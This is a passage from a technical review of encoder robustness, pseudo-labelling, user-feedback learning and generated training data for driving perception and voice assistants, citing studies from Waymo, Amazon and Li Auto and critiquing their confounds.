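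The loss occurs because the new output layer starts with random values. While that layer is still inaccurate, training also changes the encoder to compensate. These changes mostly affect features that are active in the fine-tuning images. Features that matter only for unfamiliar images change much less, and the finished output layer no longer fits them. Training the output layer first and then the whole network largely avoided the loss. Driving systems often limit changes to the encoder instead. *DriveZero* (2026), for example, freezes its visual encoder and trains only small matrices added to it.

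### Changing one condition at a time

Most driving tests change several conditions at once. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, varied five separately: rural or urban scenery, season, weather, day or night, and whether the road contained other cars or animals. They used VISTA, a simulator that re-renders real recordings from the position the simulated car has reached, so the tests were closed-loop. Most policies learned from 14 drives, all on a rural road with other cars on a dry summer day. A policy passed an episode if it drove for 200 simulator steps, just under seven seconds, without leaving the road or doing anything else that ended the episode early.

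Averaged over the policies, switching from rural to urban scenery lowered the success rate by 31 percentage points, and switching from day to night did the same. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10 points, and adding rain lowered it by 7. The effect of changing seasons varied widely. Moving from summer to autumn reduced the success rate by 10 points, but moving from autumn to spring reduced it by 85. The effects of combined changes did not simply add up. Switching to urban scenery and to night together caused a 29-point drop, slightly less than either change alone, while switching from spring to summer and to night together caused an 81-point drop.

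The researchers also gave features from three frozen encoders to a policy. DINO is self-supervised, CLIP learned to match images with captions, and BLIP-2 connects an image encoder to a language model. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Encoder | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, policy trained from scratch | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| DINO | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
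| CLIP | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| BLIP-2 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.5 |

All three encoders made the policy much more robust, but the comparison does not show that self-supervision was the reason. DINO scored lowest, and all three encoders learned from far more images than the policy trained from scratch and differed from it in size. BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds to process each frame, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 47 metres.

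Averages also hide weak spots. The BLIP-2 policy succeeded in 99% of episodes on a snowy winter road but in only 61% on an urban road on a dry summer day, even though just one condition there differed from training. Adding rural night drives to the training data raised the urban success rate to 70%.

Mallak and Maalouf conclude that training on more drives helps, and report a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the number from 5 to 14. However, the 5 drives were recorded in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets came from summer, the average rose 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. A policy trained on a single autumn drive reached 51.5%, while one trained on five spring drives reached 45.4%. Which drives a developer collects may therefore matter as much as how many.

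### Moving to another city

The usual nuScenes split includes scenes from Boston and Singapore in both the training and test sets, so it does not test a policy in an unfamiliar city, as *CityGen* (2026), a study of generated city imagery, points out. Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) separated the two cities in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained the LAW planner with different image encoders in one city and tested it in the other without further training.

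With Swin, an encoder pretrained on ImageNet labels, the planner's average distance from the human path rose by a factor of 9.77, from 0.60 metres in Boston to 5.86 metres in Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.32% to 6.19%. With one version of I-JEPA, pretrained on nuScenes images, the distance rose by a factor of only 1.20 and the collision rate fell. The full results support self-supervised pretraining much less consistently than these figures do. The table gives distances from the human path in metres. "Wide" and "square" refer to the shape of the images the encoder receives.

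| Encoder | Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | Trained in Singapore, tested in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, ImageNet labels | 5.86 | 1.11 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, wide, frozen | 0.95 | 3.50 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, square, frozen | 4.05 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2, nuScenes, wide, frozen | 3.50 | 3.83 |
| MAE, nuScenes, wide, frozen | 3.74 | 2.74 |
| Large I-JEPA, ImageNet images, frozen | 5.87 | 0.78 |
| Large I-JEPA, ImageNet images, fine-tuned | 3.61 | 5.60 |

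The factor of 1.20 is the best of 18 self-supervised settings. Sixteen of them were at least 3.5 metres off in Singapore, which is too far for useful driving, though nearly all did better than Swin. The wide I-JEPA encoder, which did best in Singapore, was 3.50 metres off when the training and test cities were swapped, and 4.52 metres off when it was both trained and tested in Singapore. A planner that cannot follow the road in its own training city has probably failed to train properly, so the large errors may have little to do with geography. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the effect of chance can't be measured.

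The ratios can also mislead. A planner that performs badly in the city where it was trained has little room to get worse elsewhere, so its ratio may look good. For several encoders, the supplementary tables give the same error to the centimetre in both cities, which suggests a copying mistake. They also list a Boston error of 1.38 metres for the encoder with the 1.20 ratio, but with its Singapore error of 0.95 metres, the ratio would be 0.69. The paper does not specify whether pretraining excluded images from the test city. If it included them, the I-JEPA encoder had already processed Singapore's streets, and the result would show the value of unlabelled local images more than an ability to handle an unfamiliar city.

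*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a smaller increase in error for a different planner, SparseDrive. After training only in Boston, SparseDrive's planned path was 0.61 metres from the human path there and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres away in three Singapore districts. This rough doubling of the error is still serious, but a ninefold increase may be due more to one planner or training run than to ImageNet labels.

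Comparing the frozen and fine-tuned versions of the large I-JEPA encoder gives a rough check on feature distortion. After training in Singapore, both did about equally well there, with errors of 0.70 and 0.73 metres. In Boston, the frozen version's error was 0.78 metres and the fine-tuned version's was 5.60, as Kumar and colleagues would predict. But when training was in Boston and testing in Singapore, fine-tuning reduced the error from 5.87 to 3.61 metres, so freezing an encoder is not always safer.

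Naeinian and colleagues also tested planners on NAVSIM, which contains drives from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They describe this as closed-loop testing, although other traffic in NAVSIM follows the recording and does not react to the planner. They compared a camera-only planner using an MAE encoder pretrained on nuScenes with a supervised baseline using ResNet34, another ImageNet encoder. The MAE encoder improved the average score in unfamiliar cities by more than 4 points after training in any of the American cities, and by about 3 points after training in Singapore.

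Adding lidar reversed the result in one case. The planner trained in Singapore and tested in the American cities averaged 48.9 with ResNet34, but only 26 to 44 with the twelve nuScenes-pretrained versions of I-JEPA, DINOv2 and MAE. Singapore had only 5.8 hours of training data, compared with 72.7 for Las Vegas, so the effect of driving on the left is hard to separate from the effect of having less data. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reported gains for every training city in its original abstract, but its June 2026 abstract reports improvements in "several" settings.

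### More places or more recordings

If local images make such a difference, a developer with a fixed budget might do better to spread recording across more cities than to collect more data in one. Jaiswal (2026) tested this in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, using a JEPA that predicts features of future traffic from the positions, speeds and headings of up to 21 road users, rather than from camera images or lidar scans. The study measures the model's prediction error, which it calls surprise, on 24,988 scenarios from Miami and Austin.

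Training on 63,000 scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset from three American cities and Singapore, gave an average surprise of 0.273. Training on the same number of scenarios from a mixture of nuPlan and the Miami and Austin dataset gave 0.228, which is 16.5% lower. Both figures are averages of three training runs. Using all 263,000 available scenarios gave 0.236, so four times as much mixed data did not improve the result.

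However, the mixture contains scenarios from the two test cities, so the 16.5% reduction may come from local examples rather than diversity. Jaiswal counters that 200,000 scenarios from Miami and Austin alone gave a surprise of 0.264, worse than the smaller mixture. But that was a single run in which training became unstable, and Jaiswal treats the figure only as a reference point. Surprise is also an awkward measure for comparing encoders because each model predicts its own features, and features that contain less information may be easier to predict. Jaiswal did not test whether lower surprise improves detection or planning.

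### Do better features produce better driving?

An encoder that scores well on image tests may not help a planner. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* by training planners to imitate the features of a large pretrained model. The large model is used only during training, so it doesn't make the finished planner larger or slower.

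All three planners tested improved on NAVSIM's extended score. TransFuser rose from 83.6 to 89.0, DiffusionDrive from 84.5 to 91.9, and a modified version of the RAP planner from 72.8 to 83.7. TransFuser improved most clearly at staying on the drivable area, where its score rose from 89.6 to 94.1. DiffusionDrive's gain came mainly from its route progress score, which rose from 87.5 to 98.2, while its collision score did not change.

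Better features also improved the planners' scores in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator they had not trained on, but the scores remained too low to call the planners reliable. TransFuser went from 22.1 to 24.8 out of 100, DiffusionDrive from 22.2 to 28.6 and RAP from 7.3 to 10.3. In the hardest group of scenarios, TransFuser's score fell from 10.9 to 9.9 and RAP's stayed at 2.3.

The choice of large model mattered most for RAP, which trains without labels for objects or road areas. Its score ranged from 79.4 to 84.9 across five large models and was highest with the self-supervised DINOv3. TransFuser trains on such labels, and its scores varied by only 0.5 points. Without the labels, the spread grew to 2.7 points, mostly because scores fell for the weaker models. Labels can apparently make up for information that an encoder lacks.

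Adding targets from VGGT, a model trained to reconstruct three-dimensional geometry, raised RAP's score from 83.8 to 86.3 even when RAP used DINOv3 as its own encoder. This fits the concern that self-distillation identifies objects better than it locates them.

### Objective, data or model size

Pretrained encoders usually beat untrained ones, but a new encoder often comes with more data and more parameters as well as a new objective. Zhang and colleagues controlled for part of this in planners trained to imitate a pretrained model. When they replaced that model with a randomly initialised network, TransFuser and RAP scored 1.6 and 1.7 points below their original versions, so the gains did not come merely from having an extra loss. The finished planner also need not be large. After imitating a pretrained model, RAP scored 83.7 with 69 million parameters and took 20 milliseconds per decision,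 compared with 83.8 and 65 milliseconds for a version with a DINOv3 encoder and 351 million parameters. The five target models still differ in data, size and objective, so DINOv3's lead cannot be credited to self-distillation alone.

Comparing training objectives fairly requires the same data and the same network. An early example is *Self-Supervised Representation Learning from Flow Equivariance* (2021), which trained encoders on driving video and then froze them. Its own objective requires features to move with the objects in the video. On the UrbanCity dataset, a simple classifier using those features labelled the parts of each image with an average overlap score of 49.6 against human-drawn regions. Two contrastive methods trained on the same video scored 30.6 and 19.0, which is strong evidence that the objective matters.

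An ImageNet-supervised encoder scored 39.6 in that test, and a network trained entirely on driving labels scored 63.3. With a more powerful classifier and a second driving dataset, the order reversed, with the ImageNet encoder scoring 52.4 and the self-supervised one 49.8. Whether self-supervised features beat supervised ones can therefore depend on the network that uses them.

The cross-city study also allows a matched comparison of pretraining objectives, because its nuScenes-pretrained encoders share a design and a dataset. With wide images, I-JEPA had about a quarter of the error of DINOv2 and MAE in Singapore, but with square images all three were around 4 metres off. In these single runs, changing the image shape affected the error as much as changing the objective.

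Individual methods are harder to judge from competition results. The RoboSense 2025 challenge tested robot perception under several kinds of shift, including lidar sensors mounted in new positions and detectors transferred from cars to drones and four-legged robots. Such shifts matter to a manufacturer that wants to use one encoder in several vehicle models. But entrants could change the network, the training data and the processing of the results together, so the rankings don't measure how much pretraining contributed.

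### Faults in a shared encoder

Reusing one encoder saves training and computing time, but any fault in it reaches every model that depends on it. If its features barely distinguish a wheelchair user from a street sign, the detector, the motion predictor and the planner may all fail on the same person, and comparing their outputs will not expose the error. An attacker could also plant a fault by training a published encoder to give stop signs with a certain sticker the features of a speed-limit sign. Developers who fine-tune that encoder on clean data may not notice, because it behaves normally without the sticker. Speech developers who share a pretrained encoder face the same risk.

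## Training on labels written by models or inferred from users

Even with a well-pretrained encoder, developers need labelled examples to train a detector to find cyclists or a recogniser to transcribe speech. They can get many of those labels from another model. For voice assistants, they can also infer labels from users, who often repeat a failed request in clearer words and so show what they wanted.

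### How self-training works

Self-training has four steps:

1. Developers train a first model, the teacher, on a limited set of human labels.
2. The teacher labels a much larger collection of raw recordings and gives each label a confidence score.
3. Software discards the labels below a chosen confidence.
4. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining pseudo-labels, usually together with the human labels. The student can then serve as the teacher for another round.

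On the unlabelled recordings, the student's loss is:

L = (1/n) · Σ m(x) · CE(t(x), s(x))

Here n is the number of recordings, and t(x) and s(x) are the teacher's and student's outputs for recording x. The cross-entropy CE grows as the two outputs diverge. The filter m(x) is 1 for an accepted label and 0 for a rejected one. *Large Scale Distributed Acoustic Modeling With Back-off N-grams* (2013) describes an early, large-scale use of such a filter, with 87,000 hours of automatic transcripts that had a confidence of at least 0.8.

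This loss rewards agreement with the teacher, including on its mistakes. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, a study from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, give an upper limit for the error that remains in use:

R ≤ Rₜ + B · Γ + B · (1 − q)

R is the student's expected loss on the road, and Rₜ is its loss against the labels that pass the filter. Γ is the probability that a label passes the filter but is wrong, q is the share of cases that pass, and B is the largest possible loss on a single case. A stricter filter lowers Γ but also lowers q. If a loose filter accepts 98% of cases and lets through wrong labels in 2%, the last two terms add up to 0.04B. If a strict filter accepts 90% and lets through wrong labels in 0.5%, they add up to 0.105B. The student may do better than this limit on the skipped cases, but it received no labels for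 them.

### Offline teachers for driving data

Because the teacher works offline, it can use frames recorded after the one it is labelling. If a bus half hides a van in one lidar scan, for example, a scan two seconds later may show the van's full length. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind at Waymo.

The system first detects objects in each frame and links the detections into tracks. For a parked car, it merges the laser points from the whole track and fits one box. For a moving car, it refines the box in each frame using points and boxes from earlier and later frames. Average precision for vehicles was 84.5%, compared with 74.6% for the team's single-frame detector. A box counted as correct if the volume it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the volume the two covered together. When Qi and colleagues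 limited the refinement stage to the current frame, the share of correct boxes on moving vehicles fell from 85.7% to 80.7%, so the surrounding frames accounted for part of the gain.

Three experienced annotators also relabelled five recordings of about 20 seconds each. Their labels had an average precision of 86.5% for vehicles when measured against the dataset's official labels, compared with 85.4% for the automatic labels. The scores are close, but the comparison covered less than two minutes of driving and did not include pedestrians.

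The researchers then trained a student fast enough to run in a car. With human labels for only 10% of the training recordings, its average precision was 64.3%. Adding automatic labels for the other 90% raised it to 70.0%, close to the 71.2% it reached with human labels for every recording. They repeated the test on recordings from a domain that the teacher had not trained on. The offline teacher's labels raised the student's average precision from 59.4% to 64.2%, whereas the student's own labels raised it only to 60.3%, so most of the improvement came from the better teacher rather than the extra recordings.

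The offline system still missed some sitting pedestrians and mostly hidden objects. Future frames help little when a person stays seated or hidden for the whole recording.

More recent work uses general-purpose models as teachers. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) labels driving images with OWLv2, which finds objects from text descriptions but is too large and slow for real-time use in a car. Two small detectors then train on the labels. *PseudoMapLabeler* (2026) applies self-training to road maps. Its teacher combines predictions into a rough map, then labels the recordings again using that map as an extra input. The student trains on these labels first and on human labels last. A better teacher may not be enough when the sensors change too. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The RoboSense Challenge*, describe self-training between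 driving datasets as "effective in limited settings".

### A million hours of Alexa recordings

Amazon used the same approach for speech. *Lessons from Building Acoustic Models with a Million Hours of Speech* (Parthasarathi and Strom, 2019) describes training an acoustic model, the part of a speech recogniser that links sound to speech units, on 7,000 transcribed hours and a million untranscribed hours from Alexa devices. The teacher processed each recording forwards and backwards, so it could use the end of a word to identify the beginning. The student had less than a third as many parameters and could use only a few frames beyond the current one.

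For each short slice of sound, the teacher assigned probabilities to 3,183 speech units, and Amazon stored the 20 most likely. These probabilities contain more information than a transcript because they can show, for example, that an "m" was almost as likely as an "n". Parthasarathi and Strom did not filter by confidence, because they expected the teacher's probabilities to reflect its uncertainty on unclear audio.

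The student's word error rate was 11.6% lower than that of a model trained only on the transcribed hours. The reduction was 13.0% for non-native speakers but only 6.7% on the cleanest recordings. When the researchers placed the device in five positions in a room, the reduction ranged from 9.8% in the easiest position to 22.2% in one of the harder ones. Unlabelled data therefore helped most in difficult conditions. These are all relative reductions, and Amazon did not publish the underlying error rates, so the results do not show how often the device still misheard non-native speakers.

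Public collections have since approached this scale. *Granary* (2025) contains 643,000 hours of pseudo-labelled speech in 25 European languages, though much similar data remains proprietary, according to the paper. Researchers are also trying to improve the labels. *ReHear* (2026) uses language models that take in audio to refine them over several rounds, and *StreamHear* (2026) adapts pseudo-labels to particular domains for recognisers that transcribe while the user is still speaking.

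### Confirmation bias and shared errors

When a network trains on its own labels, it can fit the wrong ones and then predict them with more confidence in the next round. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this confirmation bias. They reduced it in image classification partly by including a minimum number of human-labelled examples in every training batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that the bias is worse with fewer human labels.

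Random errors do less damage than consistent ones. If a teacher places boxes too far left as often as too far right, the student tends to learn the correct position. But if the teacher regularly misses pedestrians in the dark, the student learns to treat them as background.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 pedestrians, 5% appear at night. The teacher model misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, and the student model reproduces its labels exactly.

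| | Pedestrians | Missed | True miss rate | Student's miss rate against the teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 950,000 | 19,000 | 2% | 0% |
| Night | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20% | 0% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 29,000 | 2.9% | 0% |

The average of 2.9% looks acceptable because few pedestrians appear at night. A test scored against the teacher's labels doesn't reveal the night problem. It would give a better student a lower score, because each pedestrian the student found and the teacher missed would count as a false alarm. Collecting ten times as many recordings would not help if the teacher kept missing the same share of pedestrians.

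A confidence filter can widen the gap because detections in the dark usually have lower confidence. Unless the training software ignores the area around a discarded box, the student learns to classify the person inside as background. If the filter removed a tenth of the teacher's 40,000 correct night labels, the share of night pedestrians without labels would rise from 20% to 28%.

A shared teacher can undermine backup systems just as a shared encoder can. Two detectors that each miss 20% of pedestrians at night would both miss the same person only 4% of the time if their errors were independent, but they could miss the same 20% if both learned from one teacher.

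In *Pseudo2Real*, Lin, Li Liang and colleagues (2025) found this kind of inherited error in speech recognition. They adapted two sizes of OpenAI's Whisper, which learned from web transcripts, to English spoken with ten African accents. In the main tests, the teacher and student were the same model. The table gives average word error rates in per cent.

| Further training | Whisper Tiny | Whisper Small |
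|---|---|---|
| None | 106.5 | 54.9 |
| Human transcripts of other accents | 88.2 | 48.6 |
| Pseudo-labels for the tested accents | 89.3 | 47.2 |
| The same, filtered by confidence | 88.7 | 48.8 |
| Pseudo-labels with Pseudo2Real's correction | 57.7 | 45.0 |
| Human transcripts of the tested accents | 62.6 | 41.0 |

Training on pseudo-labels for the target accents helped about as much as training on human transcripts of other accents. Filtering the pseudo-labels by confidence made almost no difference to the Tiny model and made the Small model slightly worse. In one case, the teacher had transcribed "has survived" in a training recording as "as a vif". After training on such labels, the student transcribed "survives" in a test recording as "is a vice", although the original Tiny model had transcribed that word correctly.

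Pseudo2Real's correction needs human transcripts of speech in other accents. The researchers train one copy of the model on those transcripts and another on pseudo-labels for the same recordings. They subtract the second copy's parameters from the first's, then add a fraction of the difference to the student. The correction works only to the extent that the teacher makes similar mistakes across accents. For Whisper Small, it lowered the average error but raised the error for Hausa speakers from 58.2% to 78.0%.

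A larger teacher sometimes produced a worse student. In tests on five of the accents, Tiny students had an average error of 55.7% when they learned from Whisper Medium and 65.2% when they learned from Whisper Large.

### How Amazon used rephrased requests

Amazon also learned corrections from what users did after a mistake. When Alexa transcribed a request as "play maj and dragons" and couldn't find the artist, some users tried again, and Alexa transcribed the second attempt as "play imagine dragons". *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy et al., 2019) describes how Amazon used such sequences to rewrite later requests before Alexa interpreted them. The system corrected transcripts without changing the speech recogniser.

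It worked from three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and grouped requests no more than 45 seconds apart into sessions. A session ended in failure if the user said "stop", or abandoned it after Alexa failed to carry out the request. Otherwise it generally counted as a success. The system then estimated how users moved from one request to another and rewrote request s as request t when:

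P(success | t) · Σₙ Pₙ(t | s) > P(success | s)

Pₙ(t | s) is the probability of moving from s to t in exactly n steps. Suppose 40% of users whose request becomes "maj and dragons" next ask for "imagine dragons", which works 90% of the time, and the other 60% give up. The left side is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The right side is 0 because "maj and dragons" never works, so the system rewrites it as "imagine dragons".

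Human annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 rewrites from Amazon's method to be correct. A neural network trained directly on pairs of failed and successful requests reached 55.2% on the same requests, though the comparison favoured Amazon's method because that method had selected the requests. In a live test of more than two weeks, rewriting reduced the defect rate by over 30%. Three months after launch, Amazon counted 11.8 rewrites that clearly improved the user's experience for each one that clearly worsened it. A separate model judged whether an interaction was defective, so a wrong song that the user tolerated could be counted as a success.

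When users give up, the system records a failure but gets no correction, so if nearly everyone gives up on a request, it has little to build a rewrite from. Users may also settle for something else. The system rewrote "play carter five by lil wayne" as "play carter four by lil wayne", perhaps because the newer album had been unavailable and people had asked for the older one instead.

Common requests can also override rare ones. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, give the example of "play theme", which was often a misheard request for Lorde's song "Team". If the system always changes it to "play team by lorde", a user who wants a track called "Theme" gets the wrong song. They acknowledge that rewrites for rare or highly personal requests depend on the larger group of users, though other parts of Alexa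 could make personalised rewrites.

The rewrites also contaminated the next round of training data. Once Alexa had corrected "play theme", users stopped rephrasing it, so the logs made the original request look successful. The updated system then dropped the rewrite, and the failures returned. Treating every rewrite as the user's own words caused the reverse problem, because a bad rewrite made a good request look faulty. Amazon's revised system compared outcomes with and without each rewrite. In nearly six weeks of live tests across six languages, it produced 22.7% to 31.2% fewer defects than the earlier system. Both studies predate Alexa+, so their figures apply to the older assistant.

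Learning from users' reactions also carries risk in tasks other than rewriting. *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (2022) describes a commercial assistant that used a satisfaction signal to choose which app should handle a request, with extensive offline analysis before updates.

### Checking labels that no person wrote

Finding an error that a teacher and student share requires information from outside both models, such as an audit set labelled by people. In the pedestrian example, a random audit of 1,000 people would include only about 50 at night, so the 20% miss rate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Auditing 500 by day and 500 at night would reduce that margin to about 3.5 points.

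Amazon's experience suggests that audits can predict performance in use. Before launch, annotators estimated that 12.0 rewrites would help for each one that did harm, and the ratio measured later was 11.8. Amazon continued to have people label a sample of traffic every week. It also blocked rewrites that had a significantly higher defect rate than the original request, but a rare rewrite may never produce enough data for that test.

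Disagreement between models can expose some errors without human labels. In per-object co-teaching, two detectors start from different random parameters, and each trains on the labels that gave the other the lowest loss. This can remove scattered mistakes, because networks tend to learn regular patterns first, but it is less effective when the teacher's mistakes follow a regular pattern.

Wang and colleagues at Li Auto instead checked the teacher's labels against simple physics. Their model decides when a car should brake in an emergency, using the recent positions and movements of the car and nearby road users. People had labelled 10,000 driving events, mostly dangerous ones, while the unlabelled recordings were mostly uneventful, so the teacher sometimes labelled safe situations as dangerous. The check rejected a label if the teacher was more than 90% confident that the car should brake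 but no collision was due within 10 seconds.

The researchers tested the models in simulation on 2,000 accident scenarios and 6,000 safe but misleading ones. They scored safety and comfort out of 100 each. A model gets full safety marks for avoiding a collision and partial marks for slowing down before one. It loses comfort marks when the car brakes unnecessarily.

| Method | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
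| Hand-written rules | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| Human labels only | 47.9 | 92.7 |
| Plain self-training | 58.8 | 89.2 |
| Self-training with feedback | 62.4 | 81.7 |
| Feedback and physics check | 63.3 | 96.4 |
| Full method | 67.8 | 97.7 |

With feedback, training adjusts the teacher according to whether its labels improve the student's performance on human-labelled examples. This raised the safety score but made unnecessary braking worse, which a test of only accidents would have missed. The physics check removed most of that braking. The full method also penalises the teacher for labels that fail the check and stops treating ambiguous human labels as correct.

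The check does not look for dangers the teacher missed. It also uses the same list of detected road users as the teacher, so it cannot detect any that are missing from it.

Before letting the model brake real cars, Li Auto ran it silently for 10 million kilometres. Experts reviewed every decision to brake and found more than 100 correct ones for each false one, but reviewing only these decisions could not reveal times when the model should have braked but didn't. The company then enabled braking on hundreds of thousands of vehicles. Over six months and more than a billion kilometres, it reports 35% more distance per accident than with its rule-only system. It gives no accident counts or separate results for night or rain. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pseudo-labels, because the older system used rules instead of a learned model.

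## Generated scenes as training data for perception

In conditional generation, developers choose a label, such as a cyclist 10 metres ahead, and a generative model produces images to match, whereas pseudo-labelling adds labels to existing recordings. This could provide labelled examples of any scene without a drive to record it or an annotator to label it. But the label is correct only if the generated image matches it. Longer training also explains much of the improvement that early studies credited to generated data.

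### How a layout becomes a labelled video

Most of these generators are diffusion models. Training software compresses a real image or video into an array of numbers z₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

As t increases, ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, and the image disappears into the noise. A network ε̂ predicts the noise from this mixture and a condition c that describes the scene:

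L = ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

The network learns to use the condition because knowing where the cars are makes it easier to separate them from the noise. After training, it can start from pure noise and remove it step by step under any condition the developers supply. They make a labelled example as follows:

1. They take the object boxes and road map from a labelled recording, or create a new layout in a simulator.
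2. Software projects the boxes and lane lines into each camera's view.
3. They specify the appearance, for example with a caption, a weather setting or a time of day.
4. The diffusion model generates matching video for all the cameras.
5. They save the video with the boxes from the first step as its labels.

*Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study supported by Waymo, generates scenes from the position, size, heading and type of each road user, and from up to 4,096 line segments that describe the road. The generator uses the sun's position to set the time of day, because seven in the evening can be bright or dark depending on the season. It can produce the same traffic at noon, at midnight or in rain.

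How much labeling this saves depends on where the layout comes from. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out that generators using boxes from real recordings still need the labels they are meant to replace. They instead took new layouts from a simulator that contains a detailed copy of two Korean districts and supplies the boxes automatically.

### When the images do not match the label

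The diffusion loss averages over the whole image, so it barely increases when a generator leaves out a distant car. The label still lists that car, so the detector is trained to report a car on an empty stretch of road. If the generator adds a car that has no box in the label, the detector is trained to treat cars as background. Lim and colleagues add a second loss term that covers only road users and gives more weight to distant ones.

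Objects can also appear in the wrong place. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-editing model to insert objects, then a second model to locate each one and fit a new box to it. The final label is therefore partly a pseudo-label, with the same risk of model error.

In a generated scene with several camera views, one view may show the front of a lorry and the neighbouring view its rear. If the generator draws the halves at different sizes, a detector that combines the views gets contradictory evidence about the lorry's distance. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for driving generators, measures how well details match where neighbouring views overlap. The best of six generators scored 390 and the weakest 186, compared with a reference value of 571.

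Rare objects cause another problem. A box gives an object's position and size, and the generator fills in its appearance from its training data. If that data contains few wheelchairs, the generator may draw something closer to an ordinary pedestrian, and the detector then learns the wrong shape for a wheelchair. Generators also have difficulty with common objects. Image classifiers recognised generated vehicles with an average confidence of 24% to 34%, depending on the generator, compared with a reference of 56%. For pedestrians, the range was 49% to 77%, compared with a reference of 97%.

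### How detectors and planners respond to generated video

Liang and colleagues also used the generated video to test perception models that had been trained on real recordings. On video from DiST-4D, the best generator in this test, the detector reached a nuScenes detection score of 33.2%, compared with a reference of 44.7%, and tracking accuracy was 15.3%, compared with a reference of 36.3%. Tracking probably suffers more because it also depends on each vehicle looking the same and moving smoothly from frame to frame. DiST-4D had an advantage over some competitors because it receives real frames as part of its input.

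Higher realism ratings did not guarantee better detection. Human raters gave OpenDWM the highest realism score, though only 2.76 out of 10, but its video had the lowest detection score of the six, at 22.0%. The planner's displacement error was close to the reference of 0.51 for all the generators in the planning test, ranging from 0.53 to 0.58. This error may be a poor measure of image quality, because planners can also rely on the car's own recent motion.

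Wang and colleagues at Waymo tested planning more directly. For each scene, they sampled ten planned paths from real video and ten from generated video with the same layout. They measured how far apart the two sets were, then shuffled the 20 paths into two random groups 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced a larger distance, they concluded that the planner responded differently to the generated video. Even a perfect generator would fail this test in about 5% of scenes by chance.

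The generator passed in 69.62% of scenes. It still passed in 55.28% when object boxes were removed from its inputs, presumably because other road users have little effect on the planned path in many scenes. Adding the boxes therefore closes only about 36% of the gap between 55.28% and the 95% ceiling. The planner's average error over five seconds was 14% higher on the full generator's video than on real video, and 49% higher on video generated without the boxes.

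Fréchet video distance, a standard measure of video quality, did not detect this failure. It compares the overall statistics of real and generated video, and lower values are better. When the researchers removed the boxes, the distance improved slightly, from 39.89 to 38.97, even though the cars were now in the wrong places. The videos were only 128 by 128 pixels, so the test also provides little evidence about small or distant objects.

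Generated video may still be usable as training material even if it differs from real video. Training only on synthetic data usually works badly, though not always because the data is synthetic. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), a pedestrian detector trained only on synthetic data had an average precision of 19.9% on KITTI. The same detector trained on A2D2, a real dataset from different cars and roads, reached only 21.7%.

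### Better data or longer training

Most studies add generated data to real data and compare the detector with one trained on real data alone. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, found that many of these comparisons were unfair. Developers usually pretrained a detector on generated data and then fine-tuned it on real data, which doubled the number of epochs, or passes through a training set. The number of parameter updates is:

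steps = frames × epochs / batch size

nuScenes has 28,130 labelled training frames. With a batch size of 16, for example, 24 epochs take 42,195 steps. Pretraining on an equally large generated set for 24 epochs and then fine-tuning on the real set for another 24 takes 84,390. A comparison between these two detectors cannot separate the effect of the generated frames from the effect of 42,195 extra steps. A fair baseline also needs 84,390 steps, all on real data.

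Zeng and colleagues trained that baseline and developed Dream4Drive. Panacea and SubjectDrive are earlier generators. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) in per cent.

| Training data | Training length | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | Standard | 34.5 |
| Panacea and real | Double | 37.1 |
| SubjectDrive and real | Double | 38.1 |
| Real only | Double | 38.4 |
| Real plus 420 Dream4Drive frames | Double | 38.7 |

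There is no sign that SubjectDrive's generated video helps. Adding it raises the score by 3.6 points over the standard baseline, but training for twice as long on the real data raises it by 3.9. The study also lists DriveDreamer and MagicDrive at 35.8 and 35.4, but their nuScenes detection scores are about 7 points below even the standard baseline's. Those results probably came from different detectors, so they are weaker evidence.

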